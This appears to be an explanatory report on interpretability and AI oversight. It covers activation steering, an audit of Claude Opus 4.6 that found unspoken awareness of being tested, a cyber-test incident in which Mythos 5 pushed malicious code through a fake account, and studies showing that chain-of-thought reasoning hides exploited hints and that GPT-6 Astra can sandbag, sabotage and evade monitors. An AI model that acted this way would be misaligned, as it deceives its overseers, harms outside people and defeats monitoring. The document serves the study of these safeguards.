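The methods described so far mostly show what an activation represents. To find out whether the model uses that information, engineers change the activation, leave everything else the same, and observe the output. They may add a direction to the activation (called steering), remove one, or swap one for another. If the output changes as they predicted, what they changed was probably part of the cause.

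An engineer can use the J-lens to measure how much of an activation points along the directions for two words, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if a model is about to name the capital of France and swapping the amounts for "France" and "Spain" makes it answer "Madrid", the model was using its representation of the country to produce the answer.

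An NLA allows the engineer to edit a signal in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next, the explanation already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation's references to rabbits, habits and carrots to mice, houses and cheese. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. Then they replaced the activation h at that single token with

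h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half of the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

In that experiment, adding a signal for "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" in almost any context. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the explanation to describe a penalty for even numbers, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. This made odd answers much more frequent, and had a larger effect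 than steering in a random direction. The edit replaced only the idea of a reward and included no instruction to prefer odd numbers, so it probably changed something the model used to choose its answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Researchers can also use interventions to check whether a model's reports about its internal states are true or invented, which they cannot do through conversation alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted representations of known concepts into models' activations, asked the models what they noticed, and compared their answers with the inserted concepts. The models could sometimes detect a concept and name it correctly.

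In the deletion case, an engineer who found a signal for "abandoned" could suppress it and rerun the agent. If the agent then asked who owned the database, the signal probably contributed to the original decision. If the agent still prepared the deletion command, either the decision had another cause or the model also represented the same information elsewhere.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA explanations showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched, often based on slight or irrelevant cues. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka".

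Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. They used the reading to decide where to look, but the examples themselves were evidence that anyone could check without trusting the NLA.

The audit also addressed the more serious problem that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Safety tests use invented situations to find out how a model would behave in real ones, so they work only if it behaves the same way in both. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a test. But an NLA explanation contained the words "this feels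 like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The method sometimes invents details, so one sentence from it proves little. The researchers therefore measured how often such statements occurred. They sampled 50 tokens from the model's response in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token and had another model judge whether the explanation described awareness of being tested. They flagged a transcript if even one explanation did. If an explanation wrongly suggests a test once in 1,000 times, about 5% of transcripts will contain at least one such error (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The share of flagged transcripts is therefore informative only when compared with the share in ordinary use.

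Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a higher rate in tests than in ordinary conversations with users, where it was under 1%. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions in coding, even though the model never voiced any suspicion there, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests.

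Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot directly observe whether the model represents a situation as a test, so they also checked whether their measurement responded to changes that ought to affect it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, the measured awareness stayed the same or fell. Separately, they steered the model towards or away from its internal representation of being tested, and the measurement moved in the expected direction. These results are reasonably strong evidence that the method tracks something real, but the percentages should not be taken literally. In the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model mentioned a test, apparently because 50 random tokens often missed the few sentences where it did so.

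These readings mainly affected further research. They led Anthropic's team to the faulty training data, and the team plans to check for unspoken awareness in future audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not link the decision to release Opus 4.6 to any reading. Finding such awareness could reasonably have counted against the release, because it weakens the evidence from every test in which the model behaved well. Gurnee and colleagues report that removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests can bring out malicious behaviour that the model did not otherwise show.

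### An attack during a UK government test

In July 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the model's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off.

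Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, the model concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, a site where developers share code. It submitted malicious code to a project there without properly checking whether the project was connected to the exercise. When an outside developer warned that the code was harmful, the model used a fake account to make it look safe, and kept trying until it reached its token limit. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

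The transcripts record what the model did and the reasons it wrote down, but they don't establish whether it represented the maintainer as a real person. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". If the model mistook a real person for part of a simulation, it needs better judgement about its surroundings, but if it knew the person was real and attacked anyway, the problem is worse.

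AISI tried to find out by replaying the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. But a direct question may prompt the model to connect clues it had not connected before, so its answer shows what it can work out, not necessarily what it represented while attacking.

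A reading of the model's internals during the attack could help close this gap. In its broader alignment assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic had already reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This makes an innocent misunderstanding somewhat less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the model represented this particular maintainer as real. A model can represent an action as forbidden by the rules of an exercise and still treat everyone in the exercise as fictional.

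Internal evidence would also help explain why newer models attacked much less in the replays. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Researchers could use the methods from the Opus 4.6 audit to weaken the models' representation of being tested and see whether attacks become more frequent.

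AISI's main practical changes did not depend on reading activations. It no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is building real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and that it scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. These steps make sense whatever the model represented internally, and AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

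### Monitoring at Barclays

Companies that use language models have begun to explore these methods too. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at the bank Barclays, discuss reading the internals of models that financial firms might use for tasks such as regulatory compliance, investment advice and judging the tone of news. They use sparse autoencoders to identify the features behind a model's output.

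Suppose a bank's model marks a news report as bad for a company. An analyst could check whether the active features concern the company's debts or only the article's gloomy style. If the style seems responsible, the analyst could turn that feature down and see whether the rating changes. This requires access to the model's activations, which a bank normally lacks when it rents a closed model from a vendor. The bank would need an open-weight model or a vendor willing to provide the readings.

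By October 2026, the two analysts were presenting their approach as a way to monitor AI (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*). Barclays does not appear to have published a case in which a reading stopped a transaction or changed a customer's outcome. The work shows that analysts at a heavily regulated firm think the methods are worth developing, but it does not yet show that the methods improve the firm's decisions.

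A bank acting on such readings would also have to decide how strong a signal must be before someone responds. If its model handles 100,000 messages a day and a warning feature wrongly activates on 1% of them, staff will get 1,000 false alarms a day. A safer first use of the signal would be to choose which messages a person reads first, since a false alarm then takes a few minutes of someone's time and does not block a customer's payment.

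## How much of a large model is still unread?

An engineer who finds the signal for "abandoned" in an agent's model has read one of many thousands of signals. Researchers disagree about how much of the rest they can read, partly because they have different ideas of what it means to understand a given share of a model.

### What it could mean to understand 90% of a model

The simplest way to measure how much of a model is understood is to count its parts. If a model has 1,000 neurons and an engineer can accurately describe what 900 of them respond to, the engineer understands 90% of the model by this measure. A stricter measure tests whether someone who has read only a neuron's description can predict which passages will make it fire, meaning give it an activation far from zero. Engineers can also remove everything they have not explained and see how well the model still works.

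They usually judge this by the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is

−ln p.

A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 13.5%, and lower is better.

These measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose every answer depends on a few of the 100 neurons that the engineer could not describe. The engineer has described 90% of the model, but removing the other 10% would ruin it. Conversely, *Dmitry's Koan* points out that statistics on which words follow each other, in runs of three or four, account for almost all of a language model's performance as measured by loss. But a table of these statistics would not explain how an agent decides to delete a database. The essay concludes that people can interpret a network only at a given level of precision.

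### Cammarata's case against superposition

In 2023, almost none of the neurons in language models looked readable. In an Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in an OpenAI project, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Most researchers attributed this to superposition, and they trained sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping features.

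Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an AI company that does interpretability research. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model in which one neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

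In another well-known case, a signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. If the network were storing the car signal there, later neurons should recover it from that combination, but Cammarata found that none did. Cammarata also retrained the model with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either, but used one neuron for many kinds of car where larger versions had several.

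For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Cammarata counts each neuron as two "poles", because its activation can be positive or negative and each sign can mean something different. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In this account, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs started with one function that gradually broadened. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

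Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations an auditor ignores and on what counts as one thing. The second choice matters a great deal for safety. Suppose a neuron responds to unused files, then to old files, then to archives that the law requires a company to keep. An auditor could reasonably count these as one function with related variants, but an engineer who saw the neuron fire before a deletion would not know which of the three had triggered it.

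A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, although there are no more features than neurons.

Clean neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, probes and other methods that read the residual stream still have to deal with mixed features even when every neuron is clean.

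### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts, while one shared expert handles all tokens. For each token, the team kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%.

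This means an engineer who wants to know why the model produced a particular token has far fewer neurons to examine. The other 92% are not superfluous, because a different 320 may matter for the next token.

The team also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. A second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage and was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text. Telling passages about Colorado from random ones is easy with a description such as "mentions of Colorado", and passages about Utah would be a harder test. The team also switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations simulated from its description. Where the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. In a third test, the team used the descriptions to write text that made neurons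 fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This result is the most impressive because the text was new. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that do several unrelated things.

### How small is a 2.9% loss?

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that a small rise in loss from using a sparse autoencoder can mean a large drop in ability. When an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced one layer's activations, the model usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it is hard to know how to convert loss to compute correctly. The estimate also covers only the autoencoders of 2024.

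The same conversion makes the Goodfire result look less negligible. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because no one can predict text perfectly, and each halving of training compute raises the avoidable 0.3 by 11%. A 2.9% rise in total loss adds 0.058, which takes the avoidable part from 0.30 to about 0.36. Halving the compute once would take it to 0.33, and halving it twice would take it to 0.37. The trimmed model would therefore predict about as well as one trained with between a quarter and a half of the compute.

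Average loss can also hide failures on rare decisions. If an agent prepares one deletion command in 100,000 tokens, and discarding neurons raises the loss on that token from 0.1 to 5.0, the average rises by about 0.00005. That is too little for anyone to notice, even though the model can no longer make that decision as it did before. Reading neurons directly avoids reconstruction error, but the neurons the engineer sets to zero are still unexplained.

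### Larger models need a smaller share but more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured this sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which have no router and run all their neurons for every token.

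| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person who spent one second on each of 286,000 neurons would need 79 hours for a single token. A program could search the neurons' descriptions much faster, so the rising number is a bigger obstacle for human readers than for automated ones.

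The study also qualifies the Goodfire figure. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons when that expert is included. If engineers rank all the active neurons together, they can keep 12% without raising the loss any further. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but it has not checked whether this is true of Goodfire's model. The study measures only how many neurons a model needs, so it does not test the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which the group plans to study separately.

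### What a neuron contributes

Both Goodfire's 90% and the earlier, more pessimistic figures depend heavily on what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, instead examines what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron contributes "John" to the output both times, though the questions are otherwise unrelated.

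Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that an engineer usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

Even at a rate of 1%, a token that needs 100,000 neurons would have about 1,000 that contribute two unrelated concepts, if the rate applied to all of them. Shone and Dunlap also interpret the outputs with the J-lens, which misses concepts that do not fit in a single token, so their readings may miss those concepts too.

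### The objections of Potts and Hilton

Critics of Cammarata's essay doubt that being able to read neurons gives us much understanding of a model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. That criticism fits the October essay better than the November papers, which include predictions and tests of those predictions.

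Potts was already sceptical of the field's methods. The earlier commentary *Methodological disaster zone* cites a result that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering with them. It also repeats the criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis. By that standard, a neuron's description has to help someone do something they could not do more easily without it.

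Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the same report. Hilton thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right if they count different things. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each, and an engineer can describe 90% of the neurons. If the engineer has traced 100 of the million possible connections between the layers, the traced share is 0.01%.

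Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. For someone who relies on an agent, the combinations probably matter more than the individual neurons. It's useful to know that one neuron detects unused files and another detects requests to save money, but the danger comes from how the model combines them into a decision to delete files.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

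Tracing the connections does not always settle how a model produces a behaviour. Suppose an agent's model has two circuits that can lead it to call a database abandoned. One responds to ninety days without use and the other to the word "test" in the name, and every abandoned database in the engineer's examples has both properties. The engineer removes everything except the circuit for unused databases, and the model still gives the same answers. A colleague keeps only the circuit for names and gets the same result. Either circuit alone is enough to reproduce the behaviour on these examples, but the two would give different answers for a busy database called "test results".

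Switching off one circuit at a time would not answer the question either, because the other circuit would still produce the behaviour and the engineer might wrongly conclude that neither matters. To learn what each does, the engineer has to switch off both, or try databases that have only one of the two properties.

This can happen even in tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logic functions and found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and several interpretations fitted the same circuit.

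Researchers also disagree about what a circuit is. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) examines the idea that training selects circuits somewhat as evolution selects organisms, and finds that its predictions vary greatly depending on how a circuit is defined. Successful predictions about new cases reduce this problem because they can rule out some competing accounts, but they can't show that the surviving account is the only one that fits.

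### Showing that something is absent

An engineer can show that a model contains a dangerous mechanism by finding one. Showing that it contains none requires ruling out every place where one could be and every input that might set it off. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

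Developers try to make models forget dangerous knowledge with methods called unlearning, then check whether the models still answer questions on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models' poor answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but reading neurons helped to show that it was still there. Even if the researchers had found nothing in the neurons, the knowledge could still have been somewhere they hadn't looked.

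The inputs researchers use also limit such findings. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Goodfire that one purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone sees it. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that cause such behaviour.

A mathematical proof could cover every input without anyone trying them all. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, so the proof has to use some understanding of how the network works. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) discusses work in which such understanding makes proofs much easier to produce, though they remain very hard to get. Gross says the nonlinear steps, such as setting negative totals to zero, seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. No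 one has a proof of this kind for a model capable of running a company's servers.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, reported in March 2025 that they did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, particularly when the requests differed from the training examples. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

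In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved over the previous year from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering networks to "pragmatic interpretability". This means working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress with experiments. On this approach, a probe that reliably warns of a dangerous deletion is a success even if nobody knows how the model computes the signal.

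Anthropic made a similar shift in December 2026. Shone and Dunlap had already judged neurons partly by their usefulness in their second paper, which appeared on Anthropic's blog the month before. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

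### Is full understanding the wrong goal?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of trying to understand networks from their smallest parts had produced little insight into how AI systems behave. A model may take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone can compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations, just as meteorologists predict storms without following individual molecules.

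*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding as a goal. It points to progress in finding simpler circuits that still closely match a network's behaviour, including the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what a network is really doing. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reply on more philosophical grounds that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that it is possible to define how well an explanation fits a model. They also require explanations to be falsifiable by experiment.

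A large model's size is a convincing reason to doubt that one person will ever hold all of it in mind, but a weaker objection to a catalogue of its parts, which no one has to read from beginning to end. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used can write neuron descriptions in bulk, and an engineer can look up the few that bear on a particular decision. The harder problem for the ambitious programme is that describing the parts does not explain how they work together.

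### Other routes to the same action

An engineer who wants to understand why an agent made one deletion may not need to read the whole model. Suppressing the model's signal for "abandoned" and rerunning the agent can provide good evidence about that decision.

A promise that the agent will never delete a database the company needs is much harder to support. The model might issue the same command because it mistakes the database for a duplicate or gives too much weight to the request to save money. To rule out such errors by inspecting the model, the engineer would have to know that none of its unread parts can lead to a deletion. The company can avoid most of that work by making every deletion pass through a permission check that the agent cannot alter.

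The bank has no later check of this kind for its credit score. To show from the model's internals that an applicant's age does not affect the score, it has to rule out every path by which address history, length of employment and other facts could together stand in for age, or use a model small enough for someone to read completely. Switching off one neuron that tracks age is not enough.

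## Does a model's written reasoning show how it decided?

In the deletion case, before the agent prepared the command, it wrote that the database must be an abandoned test copy. An employee could have read that sentence without knowing anything about activations, and so could a monitor, a second language model that watches the agent. Either might have held the command back after noticing that the agent had not looked for an owner.

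The chain of thought is the easiest place to inspect an agent before it acts, because the model already writes one and a monitor only has to read it.

The text can also reveal things that the action does not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which AISI gave Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, simulated hacking exercises. Astra often asked for permission to take certain steps, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its actions alone could pass for a misunderstanding, but in some cases it had written in its chain of thought that the messages were automated.

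Outsiders can't always read a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had no access to the reasoning of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with an older model's.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

When a model writes a command, it uses the words it has written so far, but it can also draw directly on activations from earlier tokens, which the reader does not see. Training mostly rewards reasoning that leads to a right answer, whether or not the text accurately describes how the model got there. (People's accounts of their own reasons can be unreliable too.)

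A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the output. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect or predict what the model does, especially misconduct. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, cites research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

Written reasoning can be unfaithful and still help a monitor. Suppose the agent called the database abandoned because its name contained the word "test", but wrote that nobody had opened it for ninety days. The text is unfaithful because it gives the wrong cause. A monitor reading it would still learn that the agent was about to delete a database on thin evidence, which is enough reason to stop it.

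### The hint test

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know at least one real cause of an answer, so they plant one. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. They then ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers count how often the chain of thought mentions it:

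faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches that the hint caused.

Some answers change by chance. If 45 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but five would have switched on a second try without the hint, the hint caused about 40 of the switches. If the model mentions the hint in ten of those 40, its faithfulness is 25%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, because a keyword search can mislead.

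Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). The models chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Hints of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks.

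In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. One hint gave the answer along with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. Claude mentioned that hint 41% of the time and R1 only 19%. The chains of thought that left out a hint the model had used were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving hints out to be brief.

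In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks where they could earn a reward by choosing a wrong answer that a hint marked as correct. The models learned to do this almost every time, but on most tasks their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Exploiting these hints is closer to misconduct than following a professor's opinion is, and the reasoning revealed it less often.

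Even a rate of 25% can be useful to someone looking for patterns. If an agent reveals a bad motive in one in four harmful runs, and the runs are independent, a monitor that reads ten harmful runs has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of seeing a bad motive at least once. If the harm is a single deletion that nobody can undo, the monitor has only a 25% chance of seeing the motive behind it.

The rates vary with the model and the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, but the comparison used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Other researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake to test whether the model relies on its text at all. If the answer stays the same after they corrupt a crucial step, the model probably did not need that step.

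### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) claims that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint such as a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. If the model writes down that argument, the text gives a real cause of the answer but omits the hint that prompted it to reconsider. On this view, the hint test counts some incomplete explanations as false.

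The distinction is sound, but an omission can matter as much as a falsehood. The refusal letter, for example, gives a true counterfactual but leaves out the applicant's postal district. If a language model examined debts more closely for applicants from that district, it could truthfully write that his debts were too high, and he would not learn that someone from elsewhere with the same debts got the loan.

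### Why long tasks need written steps

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning gives developers an unusual opportunity to oversee AI. One of their reasons comes from how language models work. A network has a fixed number of layers, and the result of its last layer can return to the first only as a token that the model writes. If it has L layers and writes n tokens before it answers, the longest possible sequence of dependent steps is

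(n + 1) × L,

counting one step per layer. A network with 100 layers therefore cannot carry out 1,000 dependent steps without writing at least nine tokens on the way. In practice, models need many more than this minimum. For a hard enough task, the text is the model's working memory, and a monitor can read what is in it.

The argument shows that the model must write something, but not that the text will be in plain language. Korbak and colleagues therefore add that models tend to reason in ordinary words even when they don't have to. This tendency comes from training, and further training could change it.

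More capable models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without any chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. With written reasoning, the length of task they can reliably complete doubles every few months, so the hardest tasks still require written reasoning. But some dangerous decisions are easy to reach. An agent may need only a few steps to judge that a database is abandoned, and a large network could carry out those steps before it writes a word.

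Astra appears to be well ahead of that yearly pace. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could do far more than earlier models, including tasks that required it to answer immediately with a number. AISI's evaluations suggest that the length of task it can handle without written reasoning may have risen about tenfold, which would take more than three years at one doubling a year. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off.

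### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also measured how well a monitor could oversee Astra in normal use. Astra performed a task, a second model acting as the monitor answered a question about what Astra had done, and the researchers checked the answer against the facts. Some tasks contained a planted hint, as in the faithfulness tests. Others had only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to identify the steps Astra took. In a third group, the monitor had to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether Astra had cheated on a programming task.

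The score depends on how often the monitor detects the behaviour in question and how often it correctly clears a case without it. In its simplest form, it is

share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared.

A monitor that detects 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of innocent work scores 0.72. One that flags everything detects all the misconduct but clears no innocent work, so it scores 0.

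When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length. But in ordinary use, a monitor has to work with whatever Astra writes, which is much less than Sol writes at the same medium setting.

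The length of Astra's reasoning does not fully explain why it is harder to monitor. Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length in two tests, one of destructive actions like those in the deletion case and one in which health questions came with a patient's opinion. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed those acknowledgements.

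The wording of a model's reasoning also matters. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the wording has a similar effect on a monitor whether or not it is deliberate.

Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra, but in one test this was only because Astra hid leaked figures less skilfully.

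OpenAI released the model anyway because its tests indicate that Astra breaks rules less often. In simulations of 54,218 internal programming tasks, a monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The drop may overstate the improvement, because a model harder to monitor would also get fewer flags. But many of the serious cases were visible in the models' actions, such as changing a safeguard to complete a task, and a lack of written reasoning would be less likely to hide those.

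### When developers ask a model to evade monitoring

OpenAI also tested how far Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning. It gave models a problem and an instruction about the style of their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with this much control over its reasoning text might also be able to keep a motive out of it.

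In more direct tests, Astra had instructions to evade monitors. It could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being caught, and it was much better than Sol at completing simulated sabotage that a monitor could not detect from the reasoning alone. Monitors did much better when they also read the actions. Astra almost never succeeded against a sensitive monitor that OpenAI designed for the sabotage test and that had access to the whole record. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and sometimes did not give sabotage a high enough priority to alert the company's security team.

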